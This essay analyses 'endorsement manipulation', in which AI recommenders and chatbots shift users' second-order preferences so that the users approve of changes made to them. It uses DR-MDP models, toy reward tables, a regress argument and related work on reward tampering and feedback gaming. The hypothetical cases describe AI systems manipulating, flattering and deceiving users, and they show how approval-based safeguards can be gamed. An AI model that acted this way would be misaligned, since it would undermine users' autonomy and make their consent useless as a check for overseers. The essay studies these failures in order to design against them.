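# Endorsement Manipulation by AI Agents That Can Shift Second-Order Preferences

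## Preferences an AI system can change, and preferences about that change

Endorsement manipulation occurs when an AI system gets people to approve of a change in themselves by shifting the preferences they use to judge such changes. Recommender systems, chatbots and tutoring programs all affect what their users like and believe, and some, such as therapy chatbots, are meant to change their users. Forbidding all influence is therefore impractical. An alternative is to ask people whether they endorse the influence, but their answer also depends on preferences that a system could shift. For example, a system that can alter someone's taste in videos may also be able to alter how that person feels about the change, and so produce both the change and the approval.

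### First-order and second-order preferences

Most preferences are first-order, meaning they concern things in the world, such as what to eat or watch. A second-order preference, which much of the literature calls a "meta-preference", is about another preference. Someone who enjoys a trashy film but wishes they didn't has a first-order preference for the film and a second-order preference against enjoying it. Ashton and Franklin (2022), who write about recommender systems, sort the combinations into four types. Liking something is a "guilty-pleasure" if the person dislikes liking it, as with the film, and a "righteous-pleasure" if they are content with the taste. Disliking something is a "righteous-hatred" if the person is content with the dislike, and a "guilty-hatred" if they wish they didn't have it, like someone who can't stand vegetables but would love to enjoy them.

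A viewer who feels guilty about their taste in films and one who is content with it may click on exactly the same films. A recommender that learns only from clicks cannot tell them apart, even though the guilty viewer might be grateful for help in losing the taste. Ashton and Franklin make a related objection to proposals that judge a recommender by the "natural" drift of its users' tastes, meaning the drift that randomly selected recommendations would produce. This baseline does not account for what users want their tastes to become.

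In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) define a preference as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking for something. Under this definition, a racist instinct is a first-order preference, and the wish to be rid of it is a second-order preference, or a preference about a preference. They also observe that people seem to want their ethical views to be consistent, and suggest that this desire is a third-order preference, which would extend the hierarchy beyond two levels.

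People also care how they come to want things. Someone might be happy to become an opera lover but object to being made one by subliminal messages. Franklin and colleagues call this a preference-change preference, since it concerns how a preference forms rather than the preference itself. They find the idea in the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act, which would have banned subliminal techniques that distort people's behaviour in harmful ways. In a footnote, they add that a weak second-order preference should not automatically override a strong first-order one. This seems right, since someone's mild embarrassment about loving pulp novels is no reason to take the novels away.

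A person endorses a change in their preferences if they approve of it under the second-order preferences they hold at a stated time. The time must be stated because a person may endorse a change afterwards that they would not have endorsed before. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request she makes for unhealthy food. The assistant's developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her. She ends up eating badly, without guilt, and is truly satisfied. She then endorses what happened, though she might have found it horrifying when she gave the original instruction.

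### A model in which the person can change

Carroll and colleagues adapt a standard model of step-by-step decisions, the Markov Decision Process (MDP), to work out when an AI system gains by changing someone like Alice. At each step, an agent, here the AI system, takes an action that moves it from one state to another, and a reward function gives that move a number, higher for better. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in which circumstances, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. The horizon is the number of steps over which the agent's reward is added up. With a horizon of one, only the immediate reward counts, but with a horizon of fifty, a loss now can be worth taking for later gains. An MDP has a single fixed reward function, so using the reward to represent what a person wants amounts to assuming that the person never changes.

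The Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) drops that assumption. It has five parts, written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of states of the outside world.
- Θ (theta) is the set of "cognitive states" the person might be in.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
- T is the transition function. Given the present state of the world, the person's present cognitive state and the agent's action, it yields the probabilities of what the world and the person will be like next.
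- R_θ is a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state θ.

The agent can exert influence through T because its actions can affect which cognitive state comes next. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can receive a high reward under one θ and a low reward under another, and the model does not specify which reward should count.

A person's cognitive state includes their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate things. Carroll and colleagues group these together for a practical reason. They use "reward function" to mean roughly what the best available technique for learning preferences would produce if applied to that person today, and such techniques do not cleanly separate a considered preference from a passing temptation or a false belief. A change in θ may therefore be a change in values or only the effect of a bad night's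 sleep.

People also change without any help from AI, so a definition of influence needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use the inaction policy, which always does nothing. Under inaction, the person's cognitive states follow some course over time, possibly a partly random one. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the possible courses from what they would be under inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person.

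This definition does not require intention. Suppose a system scores highest by acting at random, and its random actions happen to unsettle people. It has an influence incentive under the definition, even though its objective doesn't refer to people. The definition's weaker point is its baseline, because it is often hard to say what inaction would be. A recommender, for example, has to show its users something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues define inaction as showing the content that an upvote-based recommender would serve by default, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

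### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example is about as small as a DR-MDP can be, with one state of the world, two cognitive states and two actions. Bob starts in his natural state. At each step the system can expose him to conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist (his influenced state) or keeps him one. Or it can do nothing, which keeps him in his natural state or returns him to it. The rewards are as follows.

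| Who evaluates | System does nothing | System exposes Bob to conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Each row applies regardless of Bob's state at the time. Natural Bob does not want conspiracy theories even for days on which he might have become a believer, and influenced Bob wants them even for days on which he might have stopped believing. Over three steps, natural Bob would value constant exposure at −300 and constant inaction at 30, while influenced Bob would value them at 300 and −300. No policy is best under both sets of values, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

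The designer of the system's objective has to choose which version of Bob does the scoring. One option is the real-time reward objective, in which Bob scores each moment as the person he is at that moment. This sounds fair because he is the one living through it. The score for step t is the reward under θ_t, Bob's cognitive state at that step, and the agent adds up these scores over the whole horizon. Recommender systems that learn by reinforcement (trial and error with a reward signal) already maximise something close to this, because users' clicks reflect their frame of mind when they click.

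Suppose the system exposes Bob to conspiracy theories at every step. At the first step, natural Bob scores this action at −100. By the second step he has become a conspiracy theorist, and he scores it at 100 from then on. Doing nothing scores 10 at every step.

| Horizon (steps) | Total if the system always influences | Total if it never does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
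| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Over a horizon of H steps, influencing Bob from the start yields a total reward of 100H − 200 and inaction yields 10H, so influence yields more when H is at least three. Waiting to start doesn't help, since each step of delay replaces a reward of 100 with one of 10. Letting Bob recover doesn't help either, because influenced Bob scores inaction at −100. The best policy for any horizon of three steps or more is therefore to start influencing Bob at the first step and never stop. Inaction would have left him natural throughout, so real-time reward creates an influence incentive as defined above.

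A stronger aversion in Bob would only delay this. If natural Bob scored exposure at −1,000, influence would become the higher-scoring choice at thirteen steps instead of three, because the system takes the penalty for converting him once while the gains recur. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for finite, deterministic problems with two cognitive states and an irreversible change. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than it could without it, a long enough horizon always creates an influence incentive.

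A short horizon would protect Bob, but not everyone. Carroll and colleagues also model clickbait, which earns more reward immediately but loses the user's trust later. In that case, a horizon of one step favours the harmful influence, and a longer horizon removes it.

Once the system has converted Bob, he approves. He scores each step of exposure at 100, and he would also give 100 to the first exposure, which natural Bob scored at −100. If interviewed afterwards, he would say that the system had done him a favour. Relying on that judgment makes the problem worse. If Bob's last cognitive state scores the whole episode, then even at a horizon of one the system gets 100 for converting him and only 10 for leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, in which raters compare replies after the fact.

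### Whether the example is fair

A defender of real-time reward might accept both the numbers and the conclusion. If Bob really does gain 100 a step as a conspiracy theorist, perhaps converting him is the right thing to do. Carroll and colleagues answer that the sum is meaningful only if influenced Bob's 100 and natural Bob's 10 lie on a common scale, and whether a person's earlier and later selves can be compared in that way is contested. A defender might also argue that natural Bob's −100 is too mild, and that if he truly minds being converted, it should grow with the horizon until it cancels the later gains. But then influenced Bob could increase his own scores in response, and the two could keep escalating indefinitely.

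Another example in the same paper seems more damaging to the real-time reward objective than Bob's. A person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in one cognitive state, and at 25 and 20 in the other, so they prefer inaction by the same margin in both. The objective still favours influence at every step except the last, because influence moves the person into the higher-scoring state and keeps them there. Over three steps, this yields rewards of 0, 20 and 25, a total of 45, compared with 15 for leaving the person alone.

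A later self's approval may still count for something, however. Carroll and colleagues compare Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or do nothing. When she is tired, Diana does not want nudges. Once she is energised, she does want them, even on future occasions when she will be tired and won't want them. The numbers in her table are identical to Bob's, so a rule that uses only those numbers has to treat the two cases alike. Yet many people will side more readily with energised Diana than with influenced Bob, though nudging her may still be paternalistic, since she may have had good reason to want to be left in peace.

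The difference between Diana and Bob must therefore lie in something the table leaves out, perhaps what each of them thinks about being changed. The reward functions in a DR-MDP score actions and states of the world, but not changes from one cognitive state to another. Natural Bob assigns −100 to the act of exposing him to conspiracy theories, which could just as easily reflect irritation at the material as horror at becoming someone who believes it. Carroll and colleagues count this among the limits of their model and suggest letting reward functions evaluate changes from one reward function to another. Tired Diana could then record that she would like to become a person who enjoys exercise, and natural Bob that he would hate to become someone who believes conspiracy theories.

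Scoring everything by Bob's initial first-order preferences would protect him in this case, but the same rule would hold other people to whatever they wanted at the start. His later approval is no guide, because the system produced it. A designer could also consult his preferences about being changed, which might be a better guide than either.

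## Scoring an AI system by second-order preferences, and how the score is gamed

To protect people like Bob without stopping trainers like Diana's, a designer could let a system change what people want only when the change fits their second-order preferences. The trainer could then get Diana to enjoy exercise if she wants to enjoy it, but the recommender could not convert Bob if he would hate to be converted. This rule works only as long as the system can't also shift those second-order preferences.

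### Asking people how they want to change

Behavioural records more detailed than clicks don't reveal second-order preferences either. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, imagines someone who scrolls past one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. They may enjoy such videos, but they may also have hated this one, thought it a waste of time even while watching, or stopped scrolling because their spouse was talking to them. The recommender records the same twelve seconds in every case.

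The formulas that rank social media posts do not account for these differences. In a simplified formula that Brown reproduces, a predicted comment counts three times as much as a predicted like, a share counts ten times as much, and clickbait and low-quality news lower the score. The formula has no term for whether users want to be the kind of people who share such posts. Yet many people will act on their second-order preferences if they get the chance. Brown cites an experiment in which the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. 78 percent of participants set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day. Brown concludes that a recommender could hardly serve such preferences without asking users about them directly.

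Ashton and Franklin (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, arguing that "causal analysis alone won't cut it." They criticise proposals that aim to remove the system's incentive to shift preferences. One is to choose content by the preferences a user would have had without ever using the system. Another is to stop the system from using changes in preference as a means to a higher score. Neither allows for the possibility that the user would welcome a shift.

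Suppose the same series of recommendations weans both the guilty viewer and the contented one off trashy films, through the same causal process. Only the guilty viewer is likely to be grateful, and even that is uncertain since, as Ashton and Franklin point out, someone with a guilty pleasure may not want to lose it. They therefore consider separately what people want their future preferences to be. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, so as not to miss out on dishes made with them. In their view, a recommender also does harm when it keeps people from changing in ways they want, since it may trap them in preferences they would rather leave behind.

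As a remedy, they propose that the recommender predict how an item might change a user's preferences and ask for consent to that change before showing the item. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's contents. The recommender could also show users what it currently believes their preferences are. Someone it had wrongly recorded as a fan of 1970s musicals could then correct it. The recommender would also have to respect users' preference-change preferences, since someone who consents to a new taste may still object to some ways of producing it. The remedy assumes that the recommender can predict its own effects on people, an ability it would also need to manipulate them.

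Idealising people's preferences still depends on their second-order preferences. To avoid the confusions of real people, a designer might consult what they would want if they had full information, plenty of time and nobody pressing them. Franklin and colleagues answer that the choice of those conditions is itself a second-order preference. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments, and would not accept a calm, fully informed version of themselves as the judge.

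### Approval judged from the final state

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) turns approval into a formal constraint. Its model resembles a DR-MDP but keeps beliefs separate from preferences. At step t the world is in state x_t, the person has preferences θ_t and beliefs b_t, and the system's actions and interface can affect all three. The preferences come in layers: short-term wants, practical goals, the longer-term commitments that make up a person's identity, and abstract values. Second-order preferences, such as preferences about which motives should govern one's actions, belong to the identity layer.

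The system tries to improve the person's well-being, as far as it can estimate it, within several constraints. The one called "reflective endorsement" applies to the whole history of the interaction, written τ (tau), up to a final step T. A function D_refl(τ; θ_T) measures how dissatisfied the person is with that history when they look back on it with the preferences they hold at the end, θ_T. It is high if they would have preferred some readily available alternative. A policy is admissible only if

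D_refl(τ; θ_T) < ε_refl

where ε_refl is the amount of regret the designer will tolerate.

Kanwal and Tran use the person's judgment at the end, looking back, because people may regret what pleased them at the time and be glad of what they found hard. A child who hates practising the piano may be grateful for it at twenty. They mention that a designer could instead require endorsement over a period of time. They leave open how to find out what the person thinks and how to weigh the layers of preference against each other.

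A standard of this kind already plays a part in training Claude, Anthropic's widely used AI system. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic trains Claude to have, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) count reliance on Claude as acceptable if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". They don't rely on the user's endorsement alone, and also want Claude to draw on what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life, including that flattery and manipulation are corrosive.

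### Shifting the preferences that judge

Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that their proposal to ask for consent would make manipulation harder but might not make it impossible, because a recommender could aim to change the user's second-order preferences and "thereby legitimately change their preferences". The change would be legitimate only by the proposal's standard, because the user would have approved it. They say that nobody knows how easy this would be, and leave the question to further research.

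Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the DR-MDP so that reward functions can evaluate changes in the person, but this would not close this gap. Second-order preferences are part of the cognitive state θ, so the agent's actions can alter them too. Even if a reward function records what natural Bob thinks about being converted, the agent can still change what he thinks about it.

To define endorsement manipulation exactly, suppose a rule says which change needs approval and at what time the person's second-order preferences will judge it. A system engages in endorsement manipulation if three conditions hold:

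- Without the system's influence on them, those second-order preferences would have rejected the change at that time.
- With its influence, they approve.
- The shift raises the system's score only by securing the approval. If the objective no longer required approval, the system's best policy would leave the shift out.

The last condition replaces intention, which is hard to establish in a machine. It also excludes many ordinary influences from the definition. Brown imagines telling his partner that she has the qualities of a great manager, which might help her form the second-order desire to become one. He also describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending lesbian and bisexual stories and music to her. In Brown's account, the recommendations raised a question that she answered herself. Outside influence may shape what people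 want to be in both cases, but neither the remark nor the recommendations depended on getting approval for some further change.

An influence that meets only the first two conditions can still make approval useless as a check. If a recommender makes its users less critical of themselves as a side effect, the designer can no longer learn from their consent what they would otherwise have thought. The third condition is met only when the approval rule itself created the reason for the shift.

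Taken alone, Kanwal and Tran's endorsement constraint can be gamed in this way. D_refl(τ; θ_T) depends on the history and the final preferences, and a system can lower it through either. It can treat the person in ways they will have less reason to regret, or it can change θ_T so that they regret less of what it did. Suppose a recommender converts Bob and then spends some weeks persuading him that a free mind should follow any theory wherever it leads. At step T he looks back and finds nothing he would revise, so the constraint is satisfied, however much he would have hated the outcome at the start. The constraint is milder than scoring the whole episode by Bob's last cognitive state, since the system only has to keep regret below a threshold, but that regret is still measured by his final preferences.

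Their other constraints help only in part. One limits conflict between a person's layers of preference. A converted Bob who is ashamed of his new beliefs has such a conflict, and removing his shame resolves it, so this constraint can favour the manipulation. Kanwal and Tran also limit how far a system may move a person's preferences overall, and ask it to keep the person's options open when it is unsure what the person wants. Either of these might stop the recommender, so the flaw is in the endorsement constraint rather than the whole framework.

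Researchers who study real conversations face the same difficulty. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in people's use of chatbots, includes instructions for telling distorted values from values that a user has legitimately developed. The signs of distortion include a user later saying that the chatbot talked them into a moral position, or resenting having deferred to it. The user has to connect the regret or discomfort to the chatbot, and if evidence of that connection is missing or unclear, the label is "Unknown" or "No". This caution makes sense when the transcript is the only evidence. But a user whose second-order preferences had shifted along with their values would express no regret, so this count would miss the most thorough cases of distortion.

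### The five-step example

A small numerical example shows why an agent would do this. The agent acts for five steps. The person starts with first-order preferences A, under which the agent earns 1 per step, but could come to have first-order preferences B, under which it would earn 3. The person's initial second-order preferences, P, forbid the change from A to B, while a different set, Q, would allow it. The agent can shift either kind of preference, but each shift uses up one step, during which it earns 0. A rule permits the agent to change A to B only if the person's second-order preferences at that time allow it.

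For example, A could be a taste for long documentaries and B a taste for short clips, which bring in more advertising. P is the person's wish to protect their attention span. Under Q, they have come to think that worrying about attention spans is snobbish.

| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Yes |
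| Change A to B at once | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 | No |
| Shift P to Q, then change A to B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | Yes |
| Shift P to Q and stop there | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Yes |

The direct change would earn the most, but P forbids it. The best plan the rule allows is to shift P to Q first and then make the change with the person's approval, for a total of 9. The person ends up with preferences B, as they would have without the rule.

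All three conditions of the definition hold. Left alone, the person would have kept P and refused the change from A to B, but after the shift they agree to it. The shift has no value to the agent in itself, since an agent that made it and then stopped would earn 4, less than by doing nothing. Without the approval rule, the best plan would be to change A to B at once and leave P as it was. So the rule protects the person's first-order preferences for one step, but it also leads the agent to change their second-order preferences.

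A designer might penalize the agent for unapproved changes instead of forbidding them. With a penalty of c points, the direct change earns 12 − c. The agent makes the change directly if c is below 3, and shifts P first to avoid the penalty if c is above 3. No value of c makes leaving the person alone the agent's best option, because approved changes aren't penalized.

This result depends heavily on P being as easy to shift as A, which is doubtful if, as Ashton and Franklin hold, second-order preferences are more stable than first-order ones. Walking past a fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants to eat now but not their wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change that wish. If shifting P took two steps instead of one, the agent would earn 6, still more than the 5 for doing nothing. If it took three, the agent would earn only 3, so doing nothing would earn more.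 Second-order preferences that take this long to shift therefore protect people in a short interaction.

Stable second-order preferences protect people less as the horizon grows. Over fifty steps, doing nothing earns 50, and the agent could spend as many as 32 steps wearing P down and still come out ahead, with 51. The agent also doesn't need to be sure of success. In the five-step case, suppose it has one chance to shift P and earns 1 for each of the remaining four steps if it fails. Trying earns more on average than doing nothing whenever the chance of success is better than one in five. Ashton and Franklin also describe steadiness in everyday life, where most of what people encounter isn't designed to change their second-order preferences. A person's wish to be healthy might survive a walk past a burger restaurant but not months of messages chosen because they weaken it.

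When the person judges the change also matters. Kanwal and Tran's constraint applies at the end, so the agent could change A to B in the first step, earn 3 in each of the next three steps, and shift P to Q in the last, again for a total of 9. The person would disapprove of their new taste for most of the interaction and approve of it only after the last step, just before being asked.

One could object that the rule in the example is careless, since it doesn't cover the shift from P to Q. Someone who wants to protect their attention span would presumably also object to a campaign to stop them caring about it. A rule could account for that objection, but only by including a further level of preference.

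### How it differs from deception, tampering, flattery and adaptation

A system could also get Bob's consent by deceiving him about the outcome, for instance by telling him that the videos will make him better informed. His second-order preferences stay the same, and he approves only because he has the facts wrong, so he will withdraw his approval once he learns the truth. After endorsement manipulation, a person may have all the facts right and still approve. Kanwal and Tran's constraint on beliefs forbids a system from increasing the expected factual error in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences, and they explicitly exclude moral disagreement from it. The constraint would therefore rule out the lie to Bob but not a campaign to convince him that worrying about being gullible is cowardly.

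The two are harder to separate when a second-order preference rests on a false belief. Suppose a man is ashamed of how much he gambles, and a betting company's chatbot tells him, falsely, that most men his age gamble just as much. His shame fades, and he agrees to receive daily offers. The lie is about other people's habits, but it works by changing what he thinks of his own. If he would cancel the offers on hearing the true figure, this is still deception. A year later, he might hear the true figure and not care, in which case the lie has permanently changed his second-order preferences. A DR-MDP could not mark when the deception became a change in preferences, because it puts beliefs and preferences into the same cognitive state. Kanwal and Tran model beliefs and preferences separately, but note that each may depend on the other.

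An agent that tampers with its reward signal changes whatever computes its score, without changing what the person wants. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2019) gives the example of an agent meant to gather diamonds rather than rocks. The numbers that set the reward for each are stored in the world the agent moves around in, so it can change them and collect reward for rocks. An engineer could compare the stored numbers with the intended ones and put them back. Endorsement manipulation changes the person instead. The code is intact and correctly records a sincere answer, but nobody can simply restore the person's earlier second-order preferences, least of all when the person now prefers the new ones. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) argues that recommenders that shift users' interests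 to earn more reward pose a different problem from tampering with a reward function, and that promising solutions to one do not carry over to the other.

The distinction weakens when people's approval is the reward, as it is for a chatbot that learns from its users' ratings, because the person is then part of what computes the score. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, therefore lists influencing the users who train a reward model as one kind of reward tampering. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) uses the word more narrowly. The chatbots in that study learned to get good feedback from users without serving them well. The paper calls this "feedback gaming" and reserves "tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects, such as changes in values, though it grants that the mathematics would allow either description. By that usage, a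 chatbot that shifts its users' second-order preferences to get better ratings is doing both tampering and endorsement manipulation. In the five-step example, only "endorsement manipulation" fits well, because approval there is a permission and the agent's points come from elsewhere.

Flattery can win approval without changing a person's standards. Carroll and colleagues list it, along with sounding authoritative and hiding information, among the ways a chatbot trained on human ratings might persuade raters to prefer its answer. A flattered rater gives a poor answer a high mark, but still knows what a good answer looks like and may see through the compliment the next day. Reflection is therefore some defence against flattery. It is a much weaker defence against endorsement manipulation, because people reflect using their current second-order preferences, which the system has changed. The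 same problem affects any standard based on what someone would endorse on reflection, unless it specifies which of their preferences they should use.

However, an AI system can also aim praise at the second-order preference itself. For example, the user of a companion chatbot might feel uneasy about how much they depend on it, and the chatbot might tell them how much they have grown whenever they say they have stopped worrying. Each remark is plain flattery, but after some months the user may see being untroubled by dependence as a sign of maturity, and approve of spending more time with the chatbot for that reason. One way to test whether the user's standards have changed would be to stop the praise and see whether the approval lasts.

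People also adapt their preferences to their circumstances when nobody is trying to change those preferences. Someone with no chance of going to university may stop wanting to go, and then stop minding that they don't want to. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences, and they raise some of the same doubts about approval. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) contrasts satisfying an induced preference with an informed commitment that the person endorses on reflection and can still revise. But in the university case, no system is selecting its actions by whether they lead to approval. The remedy there is to widen the person's options, while the remedy for endorsement manipulation is to change the system's objective.

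A recommender can move from causing adaptation to endorsement manipulation without anyone deciding that it should. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a gradual process in which a system's own objectives become part of what its users want. Suppose a recommender that learns only from clicks narrows what people see until they no longer miss the rest or mind having narrow tastes. Their approval doesn't affect its score, so this is adaptation, even though the recommender shaped the circumstances they adapted to. Then the company starts surveying users about how they feel their tastes have changed, and keeps whichever version of the recommender gets the best answers. Some versions will do well because they change people in ways they already wanted, and others because they make people more likely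 to approve of however they have changed. The company can't tell these apart from the survey answers, so it will keep both kinds, and from then on it is selecting for endorsement manipulation.

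## Why adding a higher level of preference does not remove the incentive

A designer could extend the rule in the five-step example so that the agent may change second-order preferences only if the person's third-order preferences allow it. The person's wish to go on caring about their attention span is a third-order preference, X, and it forbids the shift from P to Q. But the agent may also be able to move the person from X to Y, a general willingness to let others talk them out of their worries, and Y allows the shift from P to Q.

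| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| Shift P to Q, then change A to B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | No |
| Shift X to Y, then P to Q, then change A to B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | Yes |

The extra level of preference lowers the agent's score by three points, but the longest plan still scores higher than doing nothing. The agent now also has a reason to change X, so the person loses one more of their original preferences.

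### The regress argument

The same thing happens at the next level up, and the general argument has four premises:

1. The agent maximises a score, and what it can earn depends on approval from the highest level of preference that the rule consults.
2. The agent can shift that level at a finite cost.
3. Some version of that level within the agent's reach would approve a profitable change below it, or a change that opens the way to one.
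4. Nothing scores or restricts changes to that level itself.

If all four hold, then over a long enough horizon the best policy shifts the top level. The agent spends effort on the shift once, nothing prevents it, and the gains recur at every later step. In the original example, the second level was unguarded. Adding X guarded the second level but left the third unguarded. A fourth-order preference would guard the third level but would itself be unguarded.

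Kulveit and Hadshar made a related point in *The self-unalignment problem* (2023), an essay about aligning AI with people whose own preferences conflict. Under the heading "Partial solutions which likely do not work in the limit", they write that naive attempts to take second-order preferences into account "just move the problem up a meta level." They were concerned that the conflict would reappear at the higher level, whether or not any system had a motive to exploit it. The philosopher Gary Watson's older regress objection concerns why a higher-order desire should have more authority than a lower one. The argument here concerns only incentives, and it rests on two empirical assumptions, that people's approval can shift and that trained models pursue their scores.

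### What each level costs the agent

Suppose the rule consults k levels above the first, so that k is 1 when it asks only about second-order preferences. The agent has to work from the top down, because each level stays closed to it until the level above gives permission. It needs k shifts to clear the way and one more to change A to B. Over a horizon of H steps, it therefore spends k + 1 steps earning nothing and earns 3 in each of the rest:

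3(H − k − 1)

Doing nothing earns H. Manipulation earns more when

H > 3(k + 1)/2

This formula is a new derivation from the example's numbers, and does not come from Carroll and colleagues or the other literature.

| Levels above the first (k) | Shifts needed | Total over 5 steps | Total over 10 steps | Total over 50 steps | Shortest horizon at which manipulation pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
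| 1 | 2 | 9 | 24 | 144 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 21 | 141 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 18 | 138 | 7 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 5 | 10 | 50 | – |

With three extra levels, the rule protects the person over five steps but not over ten, and over fifty the third level hardly matters. Each level takes three points from the agent regardless of the horizon, while having B rather than A is worth two points at every remaining step. To protect someone for fifty steps, the designer would need 33 levels above the first. A single second-order preference that took 33 steps to shift would give the same protection, which suggests that the levels add little beyond delay. The reward for changing A to B is still there after the delay.

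Delay matters to an agent that values later rewards less. Suppose the interaction never ends and each step's reward counts for 10 percent less than the one before. Then up to ten shifts are worth making, which is enough to get past nine levels of preference above the first. If the discount is 1 percent, up to 109 shifts are worth making. So a designer who knew how much the agent discounted later rewards could in principle add enough levels to deter it, provided that people had that many.

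A short horizon is also less safe than the table suggests if the agent keeps making new plans. Carroll and colleagues distinguish an agent whose task ends after H steps from one that continues indefinitely and looks H steps ahead each time it acts. An agent of the second kind that looks five steps ahead and faces three extra levels won't start, because the full sequence of shifts would earn only 3, compared with 5 for doing nothing. But the person's fourth-order preference might change for some other reason, perhaps because of a friend or another product. The three remaining shifts would then earn 6, so the agent would make them.

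### Carroll and colleagues' theorem

The long-horizon part of the argument resembles Carroll and colleagues' general result about real-time reward. Stated exactly, their Theorem 1 applies to a finite DR-MDP that meets these conditions:

- There are two cognitive states, and so two reward functions. The person starts in θ₀ and could move to θ₁.
- Every transition is deterministic.
- The person moves to θ₁ only if the agent takes a particular action in a particular state of the world, one that it can reach.
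- The person can never return to θ₀.

Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average reward per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from world state s and cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the initial state of the world and s′ its state just after the change. The theorem says that if some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s′, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

for a positive ε, where the maximum covers every policy π₀ that leaves the person in θ₀, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive at any sufficiently long horizon.

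The proof constructs a policy that takes the shortest route to the change, makes it, and then behaves like π. This policy loses a fixed amount on the way, which doesn't affect its long-run average because the loss per step approaches zero as the horizon grows. Its average is therefore more than ε higher than that of any policy that leaves the person alone, and over enough steps this difference outweighs the initial loss.

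The theorem does not directly cover the five-step example, because once the cognitive state includes second-order preferences, the person passes through at least three states: A with P, A with Q, and B with Q. But the reasoning about the opening steps works for any fixed number of steps, however many cognitive states the person passes through. It can also accommodate the approval rule if the agent's options exclude any change that the person's preferences at the time forbid. Suppose that, using only permitted actions in a finite, deterministic problem, the agent can get a higher long-run average reward by influencing the person than by any policy that does not. Then at a long enough horizon, every optimal policy influences them. This extension is an inference from the proof, and Carroll and colleagues do not state it. It is not very deep mathematically, since it amounts to little more than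 the fact that a one-time loss of reward matters less the longer the benefits last. It is harder to determine whether the agent can reach a state that yields more reward.

Even then, it follows only that the agent will influence the person, perhaps in a way they already welcome. Suppose the person with second-order preferences P would be glad to change from A to C, a taste for recorded lectures, and the agent would earn 2 a step under C. Over five steps, the agent would earn 8 from the welcome change and 9 from shifting P to get to B, so it still manipulates. If it earned 3 a step under C, the welcome change would bring it 12, and it would have no reason to shift P. The incentive for endorsement manipulation thus depends on the agent earning more from changes people would have to be brought to approve than from changes they already approve. A company could remove that difference without knowing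 anything about third-order preferences, though it might lose money.

The condition on long-run averages also rules out cases in which the gains from influence wear off. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed examples, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influence gives −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, then 1 less each step after that. Its total reward is higher than that of doing nothing only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. If short clips lost their appeal in this way, a longer horizon would eventually protect the person. In another example, the two long-run averages are equal, and influence is the best choice at every odd horizon but at no even one.

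This kind of analysis still applies when the approval rule is more elaborate. Carroll and colleagues also prove that any objective that scores whole histories, however it weighs a person's different cognitive states, is equivalent to an ordinary MDP whose states record everything that has happened so far. A rule that uses twenty levels of preference and attaches a prohibitive penalty to forbidden changes is such an objective. The person's answers at all twenty levels are part of a history that the agent helps produce.

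### A level the agent cannot shift

The regress stops at any level the agent can't shift. Abstract values are perhaps the best candidate for such a level. Kanwal and Tran review research finding that people across many cultures organise their values around a few shared dimensions, such as security, achievement and benevolence, and that these values are relatively persistent. Some people would also say their deepest values are the ones they would never want to change.

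A value can still change when its holder does not want it to, and "relatively persistent" describes how values behave when no system is trying to change them. Kanwal and Tran also cite surveys in which values differ between generations, along with economic security and the stability of institutions. Even a value that cannot be changed might not protect anyone, because values of this kind shape broad patterns of choice without settling particular ones. Someone who is always committed to benevolence could hold either P or Q. The top level stops the agent only if the agent cannot change it and it is specific enough to forbid the shift below it, but the values that seem hardest to change are also the vaguest.

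### People without third-order preferences

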